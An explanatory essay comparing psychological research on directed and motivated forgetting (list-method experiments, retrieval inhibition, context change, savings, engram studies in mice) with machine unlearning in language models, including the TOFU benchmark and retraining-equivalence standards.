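# Directed and Motivated Forgetting in People, and What It Suggests about Machine Unlearning

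## Directed forgetting and machine unlearning: what is being compared

Directed forgetting is people's poorer memory for material that an experimenter told them to forget after they had studied it. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for more than fifty years. Machine unlearning, a younger practice in computer science, changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen information. In both cases, the person or model no longer produces information it once produced, but that failure alone does not show what happened to the information.

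In a typical human experiment, Abel, Kuchler and colleagues (2021, *List-method directed forgetting*) showed students 16 common German nouns, one every four seconds. They then staged a computer crash, told some of the students that the program had loaded the wrong list, and asked them to forget it. These students studied a second list, counted backwards for half a minute, and then learned that they would be tested on the first list after all. On average, they wrote down 31.5% of it, about five words. Students told to keep the first list in mind recalled 44.5%, about seven words.

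For the machine case, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained existing language models on this material until the models answered most of the questions correctly. They then tried several methods of making the models stop answering correctly about a few chosen authors. Because the authors were invented, the models could have learned the facts only from this training. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for this kind of work.

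If a model no longer gives Montenegro's genre when asked, the fact may be gone, or the question may merely fail to bring it out. The same is true of the nouns. Psychologists call a memory available if it is still stored, and accessible if the cues at hand can bring it back. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, draw a similar distinction for models, between appearing to forget on a given test and "information inaccessibility". However, a memory that a psychologist calls inaccessible may return later with a better cue, whereas Lizzo and Heck reserve the word for information that no method in a stated range can recover.

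### Encoding, storage and retrieval

Memory researchers divide remembering into encoding (forming a record of an experience), storage (keeping it) and retrieval (getting it back when a cue calls for it). A failure at any stage can lead to a blank answer on a memory test. The person may have encoded the word poorly, the stored trace may have decayed, or the trace may be intact but the cue too weak to retrieve it.

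Changing the cue helps to separate these possibilities. In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues mixed studied words with new ones and asked people to say which were which. After a short delay, students told to forget the first list recognized 78% of its words, against 80% for students told to remember it, and the two groups wrongly accepted only 13% and 17% of the new words. So people could usually tell words they had tried to forget from words they had never seen. This is hard to reconcile with complete loss of the first list from memory, although the two tests used different students and different lists, and a word can feel familiar when little else about it is remembered.

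An instruction to forget can also act at different stages. *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting* (Anderson and Hanslmayr, 2014) distinguishes stopping encoding from stopping retrieval. If the forget cue comes directly after a single word, a person can simply stop rehearsing it, and the word may never be firmly encoded. In the think/no-think task, people first learn pairs of items thoroughly, then see one member of a pair and try to keep the other out of mind. The division is not perfectly clean, because the paper discusses forgetting of whole lists under encoding but reports that researchers believe the poorer recall reflects reduced accessibility.

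### Instructions and motives

Motivated forgetting is forgetting that serves a person's wish not to remember, whether deliberate or not. Anderson and Hanslmayr connect it with protecting a mood, a belief or one's concentration. No experimenter need be involved. *Motivated Forgetting in Early Mathematics*, for instance, suggests that some students lose what they learned in a course because bad experiences there threatened their view of themselves. (Poor study schedules and a lack of later relearning produce forgetting after courses too, so the motive is one candidate among several.)

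The students who saw the German nouns were told to forget them and had a reason to think them useless, but they had nothing against the words themselves. Other experiments give a different reason. In *Intentional inhibition but not source memory is related to hallucination-proneness*, the researchers passed the first list off as practice and told people to "put these words out of mind". Directed forgetting therefore tests whether people can forget on request, which may not be how they forget a humiliation. Bachfischer and Harris (2025) point out in *Controlling unwanted memories* that most experiments on memory control have used words or images, and few have used people's memories of their own lives.

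Unlearning resembles directed forgetting more than motivated forgetting. A developer, or someone who has made a request to the developer, wants the information removed, and the procedure does not depend on the model wanting anything. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) compares unlearning with motivated forgetting on the grounds that people suppress unwanted memories and engineers remove undesirable learning. That comparison works only if the engineer's motive is treated as the model's.

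### What a language model stores

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is, using a very large collection of numbers called weights. The *Glossary* of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines weights as "numerical parameters" that help determine a model's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes layers of simple processing units that pass signals to one another, with each weight setting the strength of one connection.

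Training sets the weights. The model makes a prediction, an algorithm measures the error, and it shifts the weights slightly so that the right continuation becomes more probable. In the first stage, pre-training, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and it usually adjusts weights that pre-training has already set. Maini and colleagues measured its effect by checking how much of the correct wording turned up in a model's answers about the invented authors. For the model Llama-2-7B the score rose from 0.36 before fine-tuning to 0.98 after it. (It did not start at zero because even a wrong answer shares some words with the right one.)

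A model's weights contain no entry for Carmen Montenegro, an invented author, that an engineer could look up and erase. Training on facts about her changes many weights slightly, and other facts depend on the same weights. When Maini and colleagues trained a model to forget some invented authors, its answers about the remaining ones got much worse, its answers about real authors worsened less, and its general knowledge hardly declined. They call this effect knowledge entanglement.

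The stages of human memory map loosely onto the machine, with training as encoding, the weights as storage, and answering a prompt as retrieval. An important difference is that an experimenter can only ask a student to forget, while an engineer can change the weights directly, as most unlearning methods do. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) state in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a change in the weights does not by itself establish success. The change may amount to output suppression, in which the model becomes less likely to state the information but nobody has shown that the information has left the weights.

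### Why people want models to unlearn

Machine unlearning was originally meant to protect privacy. Maini and colleagues give the example of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on the web may answer questions about that person, who may want it to stop. European data-protection law gives people a right to erasure, and regulators have begun to act on privacy concerns, though little has been settled so far. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but a court overturned the decision, as Xu and colleagues recount.

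Another purpose of unlearning is to protect copyright. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, and a songwriter might ask that a model stop reproducing a lyric. Unlearning is also used to target hazardous knowledge, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) gives durable removal of information about biological, chemical and cyber weapons as its motive.

These purposes do not all require the same thing. Output suppression might be enough for the songwriter, provided that it holds against ordinary users. It is much less adequate for someone worried about weapons, because a person who wants that knowledge will keep trying after the first refusal.

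The obvious remedy, retraining from scratch without the offending documents, is computationally infeasible in most cases, according to Lizzo and Heck's survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). *FAME* (2025) cites earlier work in which unlearning without such retraining was more than 100,000 times as efficient.

### Forget set, retain set and retrained reference model

The forget set is the data whose influence a developer wants to remove. The retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In TOFU the forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 authors, and the retain set covers the rest.

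The usual standard for true unlearning is a retrained reference model, trained from scratch without the forget set. Xu and colleagues state the strict version mathematically. Let *A*(*D*) be the weights that a training procedure *A* produces from data *D*, let *F* be the forget set, and let *U* be the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) and *A*(*D* without *F*)

have the same probability distribution. The definition speaks of distributions because training involves chance, so that two honest retrainings give two somewhat different models. It also means that matching answers on a finite list of questions falls short of the standard.

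Tests in practice are weaker. Maini and colleagues fine-tune their reference model on the retained authors alone, which is equivalent to retraining here because the original model had not been trained on data about any of the authors. For each question in the forget set, they divide the probability a model assigns to false answers by the probability it assigns to a reworded true one. They then test statistically whether these ratios are distributed differently in the unlearned model and the reference, and the unlearned model passes if the test finds no difference. None of their four methods both passed the test and left the model usable.

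Newer methods do better, at least in some conditions. In Lizzo and Heck's privacy study, a Llama 3 model that underwent unlearning in English passed this test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. A failure means that the model can be distinguished from one that never saw the facts, but it does not prove that the model would state them.

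One problem with the retraining standard is that someone who wants a song removed usually cannot say which documents the model learned it from. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found that the choice of forget set affects both what a method can remove and what else it damages. Another problem is that the results of unlearning depend on the model's training history. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports unlearning on models that had gone through six different training sequences. In four of them, unlearning made only one particular wording of the unwanted answer less likely, while in the other two it also made paraphrases less likely. A method that ignores this history may not reliably produce the model that retraining would have.

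Psychology has no counterpart to the retrained reference model, because experimenters cannot test the same person as they would have been had they never studied the list. Instead, they compare people told to forget with people told to remember, or suppressed items with studied items that were neither practised nor suppressed. Both comparisons measure a loss relative to ordinary memory. Only the new words in a recognition test come close to showing how a person responds to something they never learned.

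### Effect size and the Bayes factor

Two statistics recur in the research on human forgetting. The effect size *d* expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread of the scores:

*d* = (average 1 − average 2) / standard deviation

In the experiment with the German nouns, the averages differed by 13 percentage points and *d* was 0.69, which implies that individual scores typically lay about 19 points from their group's average. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student told to remember would score higher than roughly three quarters of those told to forget. Effects in the think/no-think task are smaller, typically 0.20 to 0.40 (Wolsink et al., 2026). These values are not strictly comparable with the 0.69, because think/no-think experiments compare items within the same person, and researchers then often divide the difference by a different measure of spread.

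The Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted the data. It is needed because an ordinary significance test can count against "no effect" but, as Abel and colleagues note, can never support it. A non-significant result may mean that there is nothing to find or that the experiment was too small to find it. Written BF₀₁, the Bayes factor is

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is one

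A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. *Suppression-induced forgetting a pre-registered replication of the think/no-think paradigm* reports an online experiment with 150 people in which BF₀₁ was 7.84 on the main comparison, meaning the results were nearly eight times as probable if suppression had no effect as if it had one. The odds against the effect also depend on how likely a reader thought it was beforehand. A reader who had thought the effect four times as likely to be real as not would now put the odds at about two to one against it (7.84 divided by 4). The Bayes factor itself depends on how large an effect the analyst assumes under the second hypothesis, so two analysts can get different values from the same data.

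### The dispute over inhibition

Comparisons between human and machine forgetting tend to rely on one explanation of human forgetting. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025), for example, cites the think/no-think task in support of its method and says that suppression in that task "engages inhibitory control and reliably diminishes later accessibility". Psychologists dispute both the role of inhibitory control and the reliability of the effect.

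Researchers dispute the effect's reliability because results are mixed. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* cites many successful replications and two meta-analyses that found a small-to-moderate effect in healthy people, but also a series of studies that found none.

Even if every replication succeeded, researchers would still disagree about the mechanism. Retrieval inhibition is the claim that some process suppresses the memory itself, making it harder to recall. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, by the group that introduced the task, defends inhibition as part of the explanation. The main rival explanation for that task is associative interference, in which the cue now leads to competing items. When people are told to forget a whole list, some researchers favour context change, in which the mental setting at test no longer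 matches the setting at study, and others have proposed that people stop rehearsing the list. Nair and Reddy (2026), in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, also describe the mechanism as still debated for the related forgetting that occurs when people practise recalling similar items. If the interference or context account is right, the forgotten memory itself may be unchanged, and an analogy based on inhibition would compare unlearning with something people do not do.

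## How to tell a lost memory from one that cannot be reached

In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) introduced the terms "available" (still stored) and "accessible" (retrievable with the cues at hand). They suspected that people often fail to recall words that are still stored, and designed an experiment to test this.

In one experiment, high-school students in Toronto listened to lists of words, and researchers analysed the records of 929 students. Each category's name came before its words, so students heard "weapons" and then "bomb" and "cannon", but they had to remember only the words. For the recall test, half the students in each class had the category names printed in their answer booklets, and the other half had only blank numbered lines. Both halves had heard the same list under the same instructions until the test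 began, so they should have stored the same amount on average. Any difference in their scores had to arise at retrieval.

On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students given blank lines recalled about 16 words, and students given the category names recalled about 35. The category names helped less on shorter lists and on lists with several words per category. On the list of 12 words in three categories, the difference was not statistically significant.

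Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether guessing could explain the benefit of cues, since a student who reads "weapons" may write "bomb" as a guess. They used norms showing how often people name each word as an example of its category. On one of the lists where cues helped least, students with cues wrote 3.1 more words than students without them. Guessing should have added about 0.16 correct words, but the actual gain was 1.7.

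The cues helped students reach whole categories they would otherwise have missed. When students recalled at least one word from a category, they recalled about 2.3 words from it on average, whether or not they had the category names. One recovered item can evidently lead to its neighbours, which is one reason relearning a part may restore the rest. But even with a cue for every word, students missed about 13 of the 48, and the experiment could not show whether those 13 had decayed or needed a different cue.

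*Retrieval as a Self-limiting Process* (Bjork, Bjork and Caughey, 2007) credits this study with making clear that researchers must separate what affects storage from what affects retrieval.

### Storage strength and retrieval strength

In their 1992 "new theory of disuse," Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed that every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something and how firmly it is tied to other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, given the cues at hand. Someone's address from ten years ago may have high storage strength and low retrieval strength, while the number of today's parking space has the reverse. A recall test directly measures only retrieval strength.

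Learning can be greater or less than performance suggests. Bjork and Bjork (2024), in *Science Behind Learning*, point to older experiments in which learning became visible only when the researchers introduced a reward, and to work on motor skills in which people kept learning while fatigue held their performance down. They also describe people who improve a great deal during practice but show little of that improvement after a delay or in another setting.

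According to the theory, retrieval strength falls not merely because time passes but because people learn and practise other things, which compete for a limited capacity to retrieve. Matuschak notes in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition rather than time* that the 1992 chapter gives no empirical support for this claim. The theory also assumes that storage strength never declines, so it cannot be used as evidence that forgotten material survives.

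Other researchers think that stored traces do degrade. Xu, Prat and colleagues (2025), in *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting*, estimated how fast each of 33 people forgot Swahili words and compared the estimates with earlier resting brain scans. Connections within a network thought to maintain memories, and between it and sensory areas, predicted the speed of forgetting (*r* = 0.77). The researchers had expected connections with frontal control regions to matter more if forgetting were a failure of retrieval, so they took the result as support for degradation. However, the sample is small, and the model used for the estimates already treats forgetting as the decay of traces. The study also compares people with one another, so it cannot show what happened to any particular word.

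### Recognition, new cues and restored context

Recognition tests often reveal memories that recall tests miss, but they can also fail when the memory is there. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 people learned 48 pairs of words until they had gone through the whole list twice without a mistake. They then saw the second word of each pair in a recognition test and failed to identify about 10% of them. Those words were still in memory, but the first word of the pair was a better cue for them than the word itself.

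A memory can also seem lost because of how people are asked to respond. In earlier experiments, people said "yes, I saw that" as often to new words as to old words they had not attended to, which suggested that they had no memory of the old words. *Explicit Memory for Unattended Words* added confidence ratings and found that people's confidence in their "no" answers differed between the old and new words, so the yes-or-no test had missed some surviving memory.

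Success on a recognition test also has limits as evidence, because a person may know enough to pick out a word but too little to produce it. Tulving and Pearlstone therefore thought comparisons of recognition with recall were only partly relevant to their question.

Success with a new cue is more informative because the person has to supply the word. Failure may only mean that the experimenter chose a poor cue, since a weak associate that accompanied a word at study can help more than a strong associate that did not. Researchers who study suppression also change the cue because the original may now lead to competing items. An independent-probe test is meant to avoid this problem.

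Context is a broader kind of cue. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, cite experiments in which surroundings strongly affected recall, and one in which people recalled more after imagining themselves back where they had learned the material. Restoring the earlier mental context can also reduce list-method directed forgetting.

### Recovery without help, and indirect measures

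Memories sometimes return with no new cue. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment by Tulving in which people studied one list and tried to recall it three times in a row. Only about half the words came back on all three tests. If someone misses a word on one test and recalls it on the next without studying it again, the word must still have been in storage when they missed it.

Recovery over days is harder to interpret. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes rats that had learned to fear a signal or place. Researchers reminded the rats of it, then infused a drug that blocks protein production into the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The rats showed less fear in a test a day later, but in a test after six days the fear had returned. This suggests that the memory was intact but temporarily could not be retrieved, although the drug may instead have weakened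 the memory without erasing it, and the reminder may have let the rats learn again on top of what remained.

Indirect, or implicit, measures test memory without asking people to remember. An experimenter might ask someone to fill in a word's missing letters and see whether words from an earlier list come more readily than others. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988) reviewed indirect and direct measures and found both parallel effects and more complex patterns. An indirect effect is good evidence that the earlier experience left some mark, but the mark may be slight. A person can complete "cannon" more easily after seeing it recently, yet have no record of which list it was on. Some people also notice the connection to the earlier list and start recalling on purpose, which turns the indirect test into a direct one.

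### Savings

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first systematic experiments on forgetting in 1885, measured how much faster he relearned a list than he had learned it:

savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn

Suppose someone first needs 10 trials to learn a list and later relearns it in 4. Savings are (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%. But people get better at learning lists with practice, so a comparable new list might now take this person 9 trials. One of the six saved trials is then due to practice, and only the other five are evidence of a surviving trace. Those five are 50% of the original 10 trials, or 56% of the 9 that a new list now takes. If the new list had also taken 4 trials, the 60% savings would not have been evidence of any memory for the old list.

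Ebbinghaus's own data show how sensitive the measure can be. He read lists of nonsense syllables a fixed number of times one day and finished learning them the next. On the second day, he needed 1,270 seconds to learn lists he had not read before, 1,167 for lists he had read 8 times and 454 for lists he had read 64 times. Each reading on the first day therefore saved about 13 seconds on the second.

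Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, explain why such numbers are useful. Suppose study strengthens a memory at a steady rate *v*, so that *L* seconds of study bring it to the strength needed for recall, *vL*. After a delay *t*, a fraction *f*(*t*) of that strength is left. Relearning, which takes *L*ₜ seconds, has to make up the difference:

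*vL* = *vL* · *f*(*t*) + *vL*ₜ

Dividing by *vL* and rearranging gives

(*L* − *L*ₜ) / *L* = *f*(*t*)

The left side is the formula for savings, so savings equal the fraction of the memory that remains, however strong it was at first. For Ebbinghaus's lists, this was about a third after 24 hours. The result depends on a steady rate of learning. If the first seconds of study add more to the memory than later ones, a saving of 60% need not mean that 60% of the memory is left. Thomas Nelson, a psychologist who revived the method in the 1970s, gave this as one reason why others had abandoned the method.

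The forgetting curve itself has replicated well. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, obtained a very similar curve, except that savings after 31 days were much lower. They suggest that their subject may have learned more lists in the meantime than Ebbinghaus did, though they could not check this.

Nelson's version of the method included a control. People learned pairs of a number and a noun, such as 17 and "queen", and came back later for a memory test. Nelson then had them learn the pairs they had missed, with some unchanged and the rest shuffled so that each number went with a different noun. The numbers and nouns were equally familiar in both kinds of pair, so if people learned the unchanged pairs faster, they must have kept something of the link between number and noun. In 1978 Nelson found this faster learning even for pairs that people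 had neither recalled nor recognized.

Groninger and Groninger suspected that this comparison had been biased against recognition, because Nelson's subjects had first learned the pairs by practising recall. They had 35 students learn 20 pairs by recognition instead, and tested them two to four weeks later. The students failed on more than 80% of the pairs when asked to recall them, and they could not recognize most of those either. After one more look, they recalled 38.3% of the unrecognized old pairs within eight seconds, against 25.3% of the shuffled ones. With no time limit, the gap narrowed to 38.3% against 31.3% and was only just significant.

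These savings may be exaggerated, because a faint memory of the old pair might have interfered with learning the shuffled one and made the old pairs look better by comparison. But that interference would itself require a surviving memory. It is also unclear what survives. Groninger and Groninger give the example of a student who had linked 49 with "money" through the gold rush of 1849. Relearning might strengthen a faint link between the number and the word, or it might bring the gold rush back to mind.

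Savings can apparently last most of a lifetime. As a doctoral student in 1954, Richard Atkinson memorized sequences of adjectives so that he could score other people's attempts at them. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) had him relearn some of the words 67 years later, half in the old order and half scrambled. Over 15 rounds he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the old order and 1.6 in the scrambled one, without realizing that the words came from his dissertation. Maxcey and colleagues treat this as an anecdote, and with one person and two short lists, the difference could be chance.

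Their other case shows why the control matters. Twenty-two years after training for 74 hours to search for certain shapes, Denis Cousineau practised with them again and soon approached his old speed. He then practised with unfamiliar shapes of the same kind. He had to learn these from scratch, but he still did better than when he first took up the task. Without the unfamiliar shapes, his general skill at searching would have looked like memory of the old ones.

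### Memories in amnesic mice

All of these tests give a person a cue to respond to. In mice, researchers can skip the cue and activate the brain cells directly. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, used mice in which hippocampal cells that were active during training began to make a light-sensitive protein. Blue light could then switch those cells on.

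The researchers put the mice in a chamber and gave them electric shocks to the feet. Mice normally freeze when they return to such a place. Immediately after training, some received a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, and the others received salt water. A day later, the drugged mice froze much less than the others in the same chamber. The next day, the researchers put all the mice in a different chamber and turned the light on and off. Both groups froze to the same degree when it was on, and neither froze when it was off. On the third day, the drugged mice still froze less in the original chamber.

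To check whether light would make any mouse freeze, whatever it remembered, the researchers tagged cells in mice that visited the chamber without being shocked. These mice did not freeze when the light came on. In another control, the researchers disrupted memory formation by interfering with cells further along in the hippocampus during training, and light later produced no freezing in those mice either. The drugged mice had therefore kept something that mice which never properly formed the memory lacked.

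In a further experiment, the researchers tagged the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless chamber, gave some of the mice the drug, and later switched those cells on while shocking the mice somewhere else. Mice with and without the drug then froze in the harmless chamber but not in another one, so the trace that survived the drug held information about one particular place.

The tagged cells of drugged mice had no stronger connections than their untagged neighbours, but they were still more likely to be connected to other tagged cells than to untagged ones. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the pattern of connections holds the memory, and that strengthening the connections lets ordinary cues retrieve it. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Silent memory engrams*, calls memory traces like those in the drugged mice "silent engrams". An engram is the physical record of a memory.

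*Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* is closer to ordinary forgetting than a drug injected after training, because it concerns memories that mice lose naturally as they grow up. Researchers trained mice with shocks at 17 days old and tagged the active cells. At 63 days, shining light on those cells made the mice freeze, while mice that had received no shocks in infancy did not. Ryan and a colleague, Paul Frankland, have since proposed that forgetting in general reflects weaker access to such cells, according to *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* (Gisquet-Verrier, 2022). The mouse experiments show that this can happen, but not how often, and they did not involve any instruction to forget.

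### What a failed test can show

If people produce more of the old material than guessing, practice or fresh learning can explain, some of it was still stored. If they produce none, the memory may be gone, or a different test might have found it. Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus made this point in 1980 against the view that the brain keeps everything it learns. Some forgotten memories come back, but that is little evidence about the ones that never do. Maxcey and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the idea that memories are permanent, call it "probably untestable and unverifiable".

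A failed test can still be evidence that a memory is lost, and the evidence is stronger when the test is better at retrieving surviving memories. Suppose a test retrieves 70% of surviving memories, and people guess correctly 5% of the time when the memory is gone. The probability of failure is then 0.95 if the memory is gone and 0.30 if it survives, so a failure favours loss by about three to one. If the test retrieved only 20% of surviving memories, the probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.80, and a failure would be very weak evidence of loss. Several failures are stronger evidence than one, but not as strong as multiplying the ratios would suggest, because a memory that is hard to reach by one route is often hard to reach by others.

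A workable definition, therefore, is that a memory is lost when no test can distinguish the person from someone who never learned the material. Failing to recall something is not enough, and neither is failing to recognize it, as Nelson's pairs showed. This is why the controls matter so much: the new list, the shuffled pairs and the mice that received no shocks all stand in for a learner who never had the memory.

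In practice, researchers can only say that the tests they tried found no difference, and how large a difference those tests could have detected. A better test may still find one. Researchers who could only return the drugged mice to their chamber would have had little reason to think so much of the memory was still there.

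## Forgetting a whole list on instruction

The staged computer crash that Abel and colleagues used is one version of a procedure called the list method. People study list 1, receive a cue to forget or remember it, study list 2, and are then tested on both lists, whatever the cue was. Instead of staging a crash, some experimenters tell people that list 1 was only practice. Nobody knows while studying list 1 that a cue to forget is coming, so the forget and remember groups should learn it equally well. Any difference in how much of list 1 they recall must come from something that happened after the cue.

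Experimenters can fool a person this way only once. *Continuing Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information* (Bjork and Bjork, 1996) avoided the problem by telling people beforehand that a row of minus signs halfway through a list meant the first half would not count, and by never asking them to recall it. The same people could then go through many lists, some with a cue to forget, some with a cue to remember, and some with pairs of shapes to compare in place of the first half. But the researchers could observe the forgotten words only indirectly, for instance through their effect on recall of the second half.

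Telling people to forget list 1 usually makes them recall less of it and more of list 2. Abel and Bäuml (2019), in *List-method directed forgetting after prolonged retention interval*, found both effects in an experiment with 128 students. Each list contained 12 words to learn and 12 to rate for pleasantness. Students told to remember list 1 recalled 32.2% of it, while those told to forget it recalled 21.4%. When the test came half a minute after list 2, students told to forget list 1 recalled 59.6% of the list 2 words they had tried to learn, compared with 42.5% for the others. This 17-point improvement fell to about 3 points when the test came after 20 minutes. The students always recalled list 1 first, which tends to shrink the improvement for list 2, and two other experiments in the paper found no reliable improvement.

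The benefit can be large enough to cancel proactive interference, the harm that list 1 normally does to recall of list 2. In Bjork and Bjork's experiments, people told to forget the first half recalled the second half about as well as when the first half had contained no words.

The forget cue's two effects, worse recall of list 1 and better recall of list 2, can occur separately. *Forgetting and cognitive inhibition* (Bäuml, Abel and Kliegl, 2020) describes studies that found either one without the other. A longer second list increases the forgetting of list 1 but reduces the improvement on list 2. That improvement may come partly from better study of list 2, because people switch to a better strategy after the cue or start the new list afresh. Worse recall of list 1 is therefore the better guide to what happens to the forgotten words.

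People might also recall fewer words because they hold some back to please the experimenter. *Testing the context-change account of list-method directed forgetting* (Abel and Bäuml, 2017) cites a 1999 experiment that makes this unlikely. In that experiment, the instruction to forget still reduced recall when people earned money for each word they recalled. The paper also cites studies that found the same effect with pictures, habits and memories of people's own lives.

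### A cue after every word

In the item method, a cue to remember or forget follows each word. The results look similar to those of the list method on a recall test, but *Retrieval Inhibition in Directed Forgetting and Posthypnotic Amnesia* (Basden and colleagues, 1994) reports that the two methods differ on a recognition test. People who received a cue after each word recalled and recognized fewer of the words they were told to forget. People who received one cue for a whole list also recalled fewer of those words but recognized them normally. Basden, Basden and Gargano had reported the same pattern in 1993.

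Researchers usually attribute forgetting in the item method to weaker encoding, since people can stop rehearsing a word as soon as they get the cue to forget it. In the list method, people have already tried to learn all of list 1 before they are told to forget it, so encoding during list 1 cannot explain why they later recall it less well.

### Selective rehearsal

People could still strengthen their memory of list 1 after being told to remember or forget it. According to the selective-rehearsal account, which Robert Bjork put forward in 1970, people told to remember list 1 keep rehearsing it while they study list 2, while people told to forget it stop. The forget group would then recall less of list 1 because they had practiced it less.

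Several early results fitted this account. Geiselman, Bjork and Fishman (1983), in *Disrupted Retrieval in Directed Forgetting*, note that the gain for remembered items was often about as large as the loss for forgotten ones, as if the cue to forget had moved effort from one to the other. The cue had little or no effect if it came only at recall, when there was nothing left to rehearse.

Geiselman and colleagues then devised a test using words that nobody had a reason to rehearse. Students in Los Angeles heard 48 nouns, one every seven seconds. Before each noun, a recorded voice told them either to learn it for a later test or to judge how pleasant it was, and the two instructions alternated. The researchers told the students that they were running two studies at once to save time. Halfway through, some students heard that the first half had been practice and that they should forget the words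 they had been learning. This instruction to forget did not mention the judged words.

Students told to forget recalled fewer of both the judged and the learned words from the first half. If the cue had merely stopped rehearsal, it should not have affected the judged words. None of the 32 students who took the recall test said afterwards that they had expected a test on the judged words.

Students might still have accidentally rehearsed some judged words by confusing them with the words to learn. In a second experiment, the researchers used names of living things as the words to learn and names of objects as the words to judge, or the reverse, and the instruction to forget still reduced recall of the judged words. Students told to forget might also have written down the second half first and lost the first half in the meantime. They did tend to recall the words in that order, but the result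 was the same in a further experiment in which the researchers dictated the order.

Abel and Bäuml repeated the experiment in 2019 and found that the instruction to forget reduced recall of both kinds of words by a similar amount. Sixteen of their 128 students said they had not fully believed the judged words were irrelevant, but excluding these students did not change the result. Lost rehearsal may still add to the forgetting of learned words. In Geiselman and colleagues' first experiment, the instruction reduced recall more for learned words than for judged ones, as would be expected if the learned words lost rehearsal in addition to whatever affected both.

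Recognition is another problem for the selective rehearsal account, because extra practice should make words easier to recognize as well as recall. Many researchers have dropped the account for these reasons, but Sheard and MacLeod argued for its return in 2005, and a version of it reappears in the debate about long delays.

### Retrieval inhibition

Geiselman and colleagues concluded that a forget cue triggers a process that blocks retrieval of what came before it. This retrieval inhibition is thought to act on the memory of the whole episode, not on the record of each word. Judged words become harder to recall because they belong to the same stretch of time.

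Other details of the students' recall supported the same conclusion. Students told to forget were often unsure when they had heard the words they did recall. They assigned 63% of the learned words from the first half to the correct half, compared with 92% for students told to remember. For judged words, the figures were 36% and 72%. (The differences were much smaller in the second experiment.) Students told to forget also recalled the words in an order that bore little relation to the order they had heard them in. The researchers compared this to posthypnotic amnesia, in which people who forget something at a hypnotist's suggestion recall the remaining fragments out of order.

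If inhibition takes effort, a distraction should weaken it. Bäuml and colleagues describe two experiments in which people had to count vowels or keep digits in mind while they studied list 2. This reduced or abolished the forgetting of list 1. In another study, researchers magnetically stimulated part of the prefrontal cortex during list 2, and people forgot more of list 1. The prefrontal cortex contributes to many kinds of mental control, so the stimulation result is stronger evidence that some kind of control is involved than it is of what that control does.

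The timing also suggests that something happens during list 2. Abel and colleagues had half of their 400 students count backwards instead of studying a second list. Among those who studied a second list, students told to forget list 1 recalled 13 points less of it than the others after half a minute, and 11 points less after 20 minutes. Without a second list, students told to forget recalled slightly more than the others at both delays, though the differences were not significant. Defenders of inhibition take this to mean that people suppress list 1 only when it gets in the way of learning something new. Whether a second list is always necessary is disputed, however, as in *Successful list-method directed forgetting without retroactive interference of post-instruction learning* (Racsmány, Demeter and Szöllősi, 2019).

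A more general criticism of the inhibition account is that it is vague. Bäuml and colleagues, who think inhibition probably contributes to some kinds of forgetting, concede that the original account does not specify when inhibition acts or how long it lasts. Researchers decided that it acts during list 2 after finding that the second list mattered, and that it lasts a long time after finding that the forgetting persisted. Because they based these details on the findings, the same findings provide little support for the account.

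### Context change

Sahakyan and Kelley proposed in 2002 that the forget cue makes people change their mental context, the thoughts, moods and surroundings that accompany an experience. Someone told that list 1 was a mistake may deliberately turn to other thoughts. At the test, their state of mind no longer matches their state of mind during list 1, so it does little to help them recall those words.

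If this is right, other ways of changing the mental context should have the same effect, even without an instruction to forget. Sahakyan and Kelley had people imagine something unrelated between the lists, such as what they would do if they were invisible. These people also recalled less of list 1. Later studies found more parallels between the two kinds of forgetting, such as that both can depend on studying a second list and both affect words from different parts of list 1 in similar ways.

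In *Theoretical implications of extralist probes for directed forgetting*, Sahakyan and Goodmon (2010) tested memory for a list using cues that were not on it but were related to its words. People told to forget the list still recalled less in all five experiments. A word's associates (other words that it brings to mind) normally affect how well people can recall it from such a cue, and the instruction to forget weakened this effect. Sahakyan and Goodmon took the results as support for context change and a challenge to inhibition. Their argument rests on how the associates' influence changed, because poorer recall with a new cue does not by itself distinguish the two accounts. Someone who has trouble getting back to the memory of studying the list might do worse with many kinds of cue.

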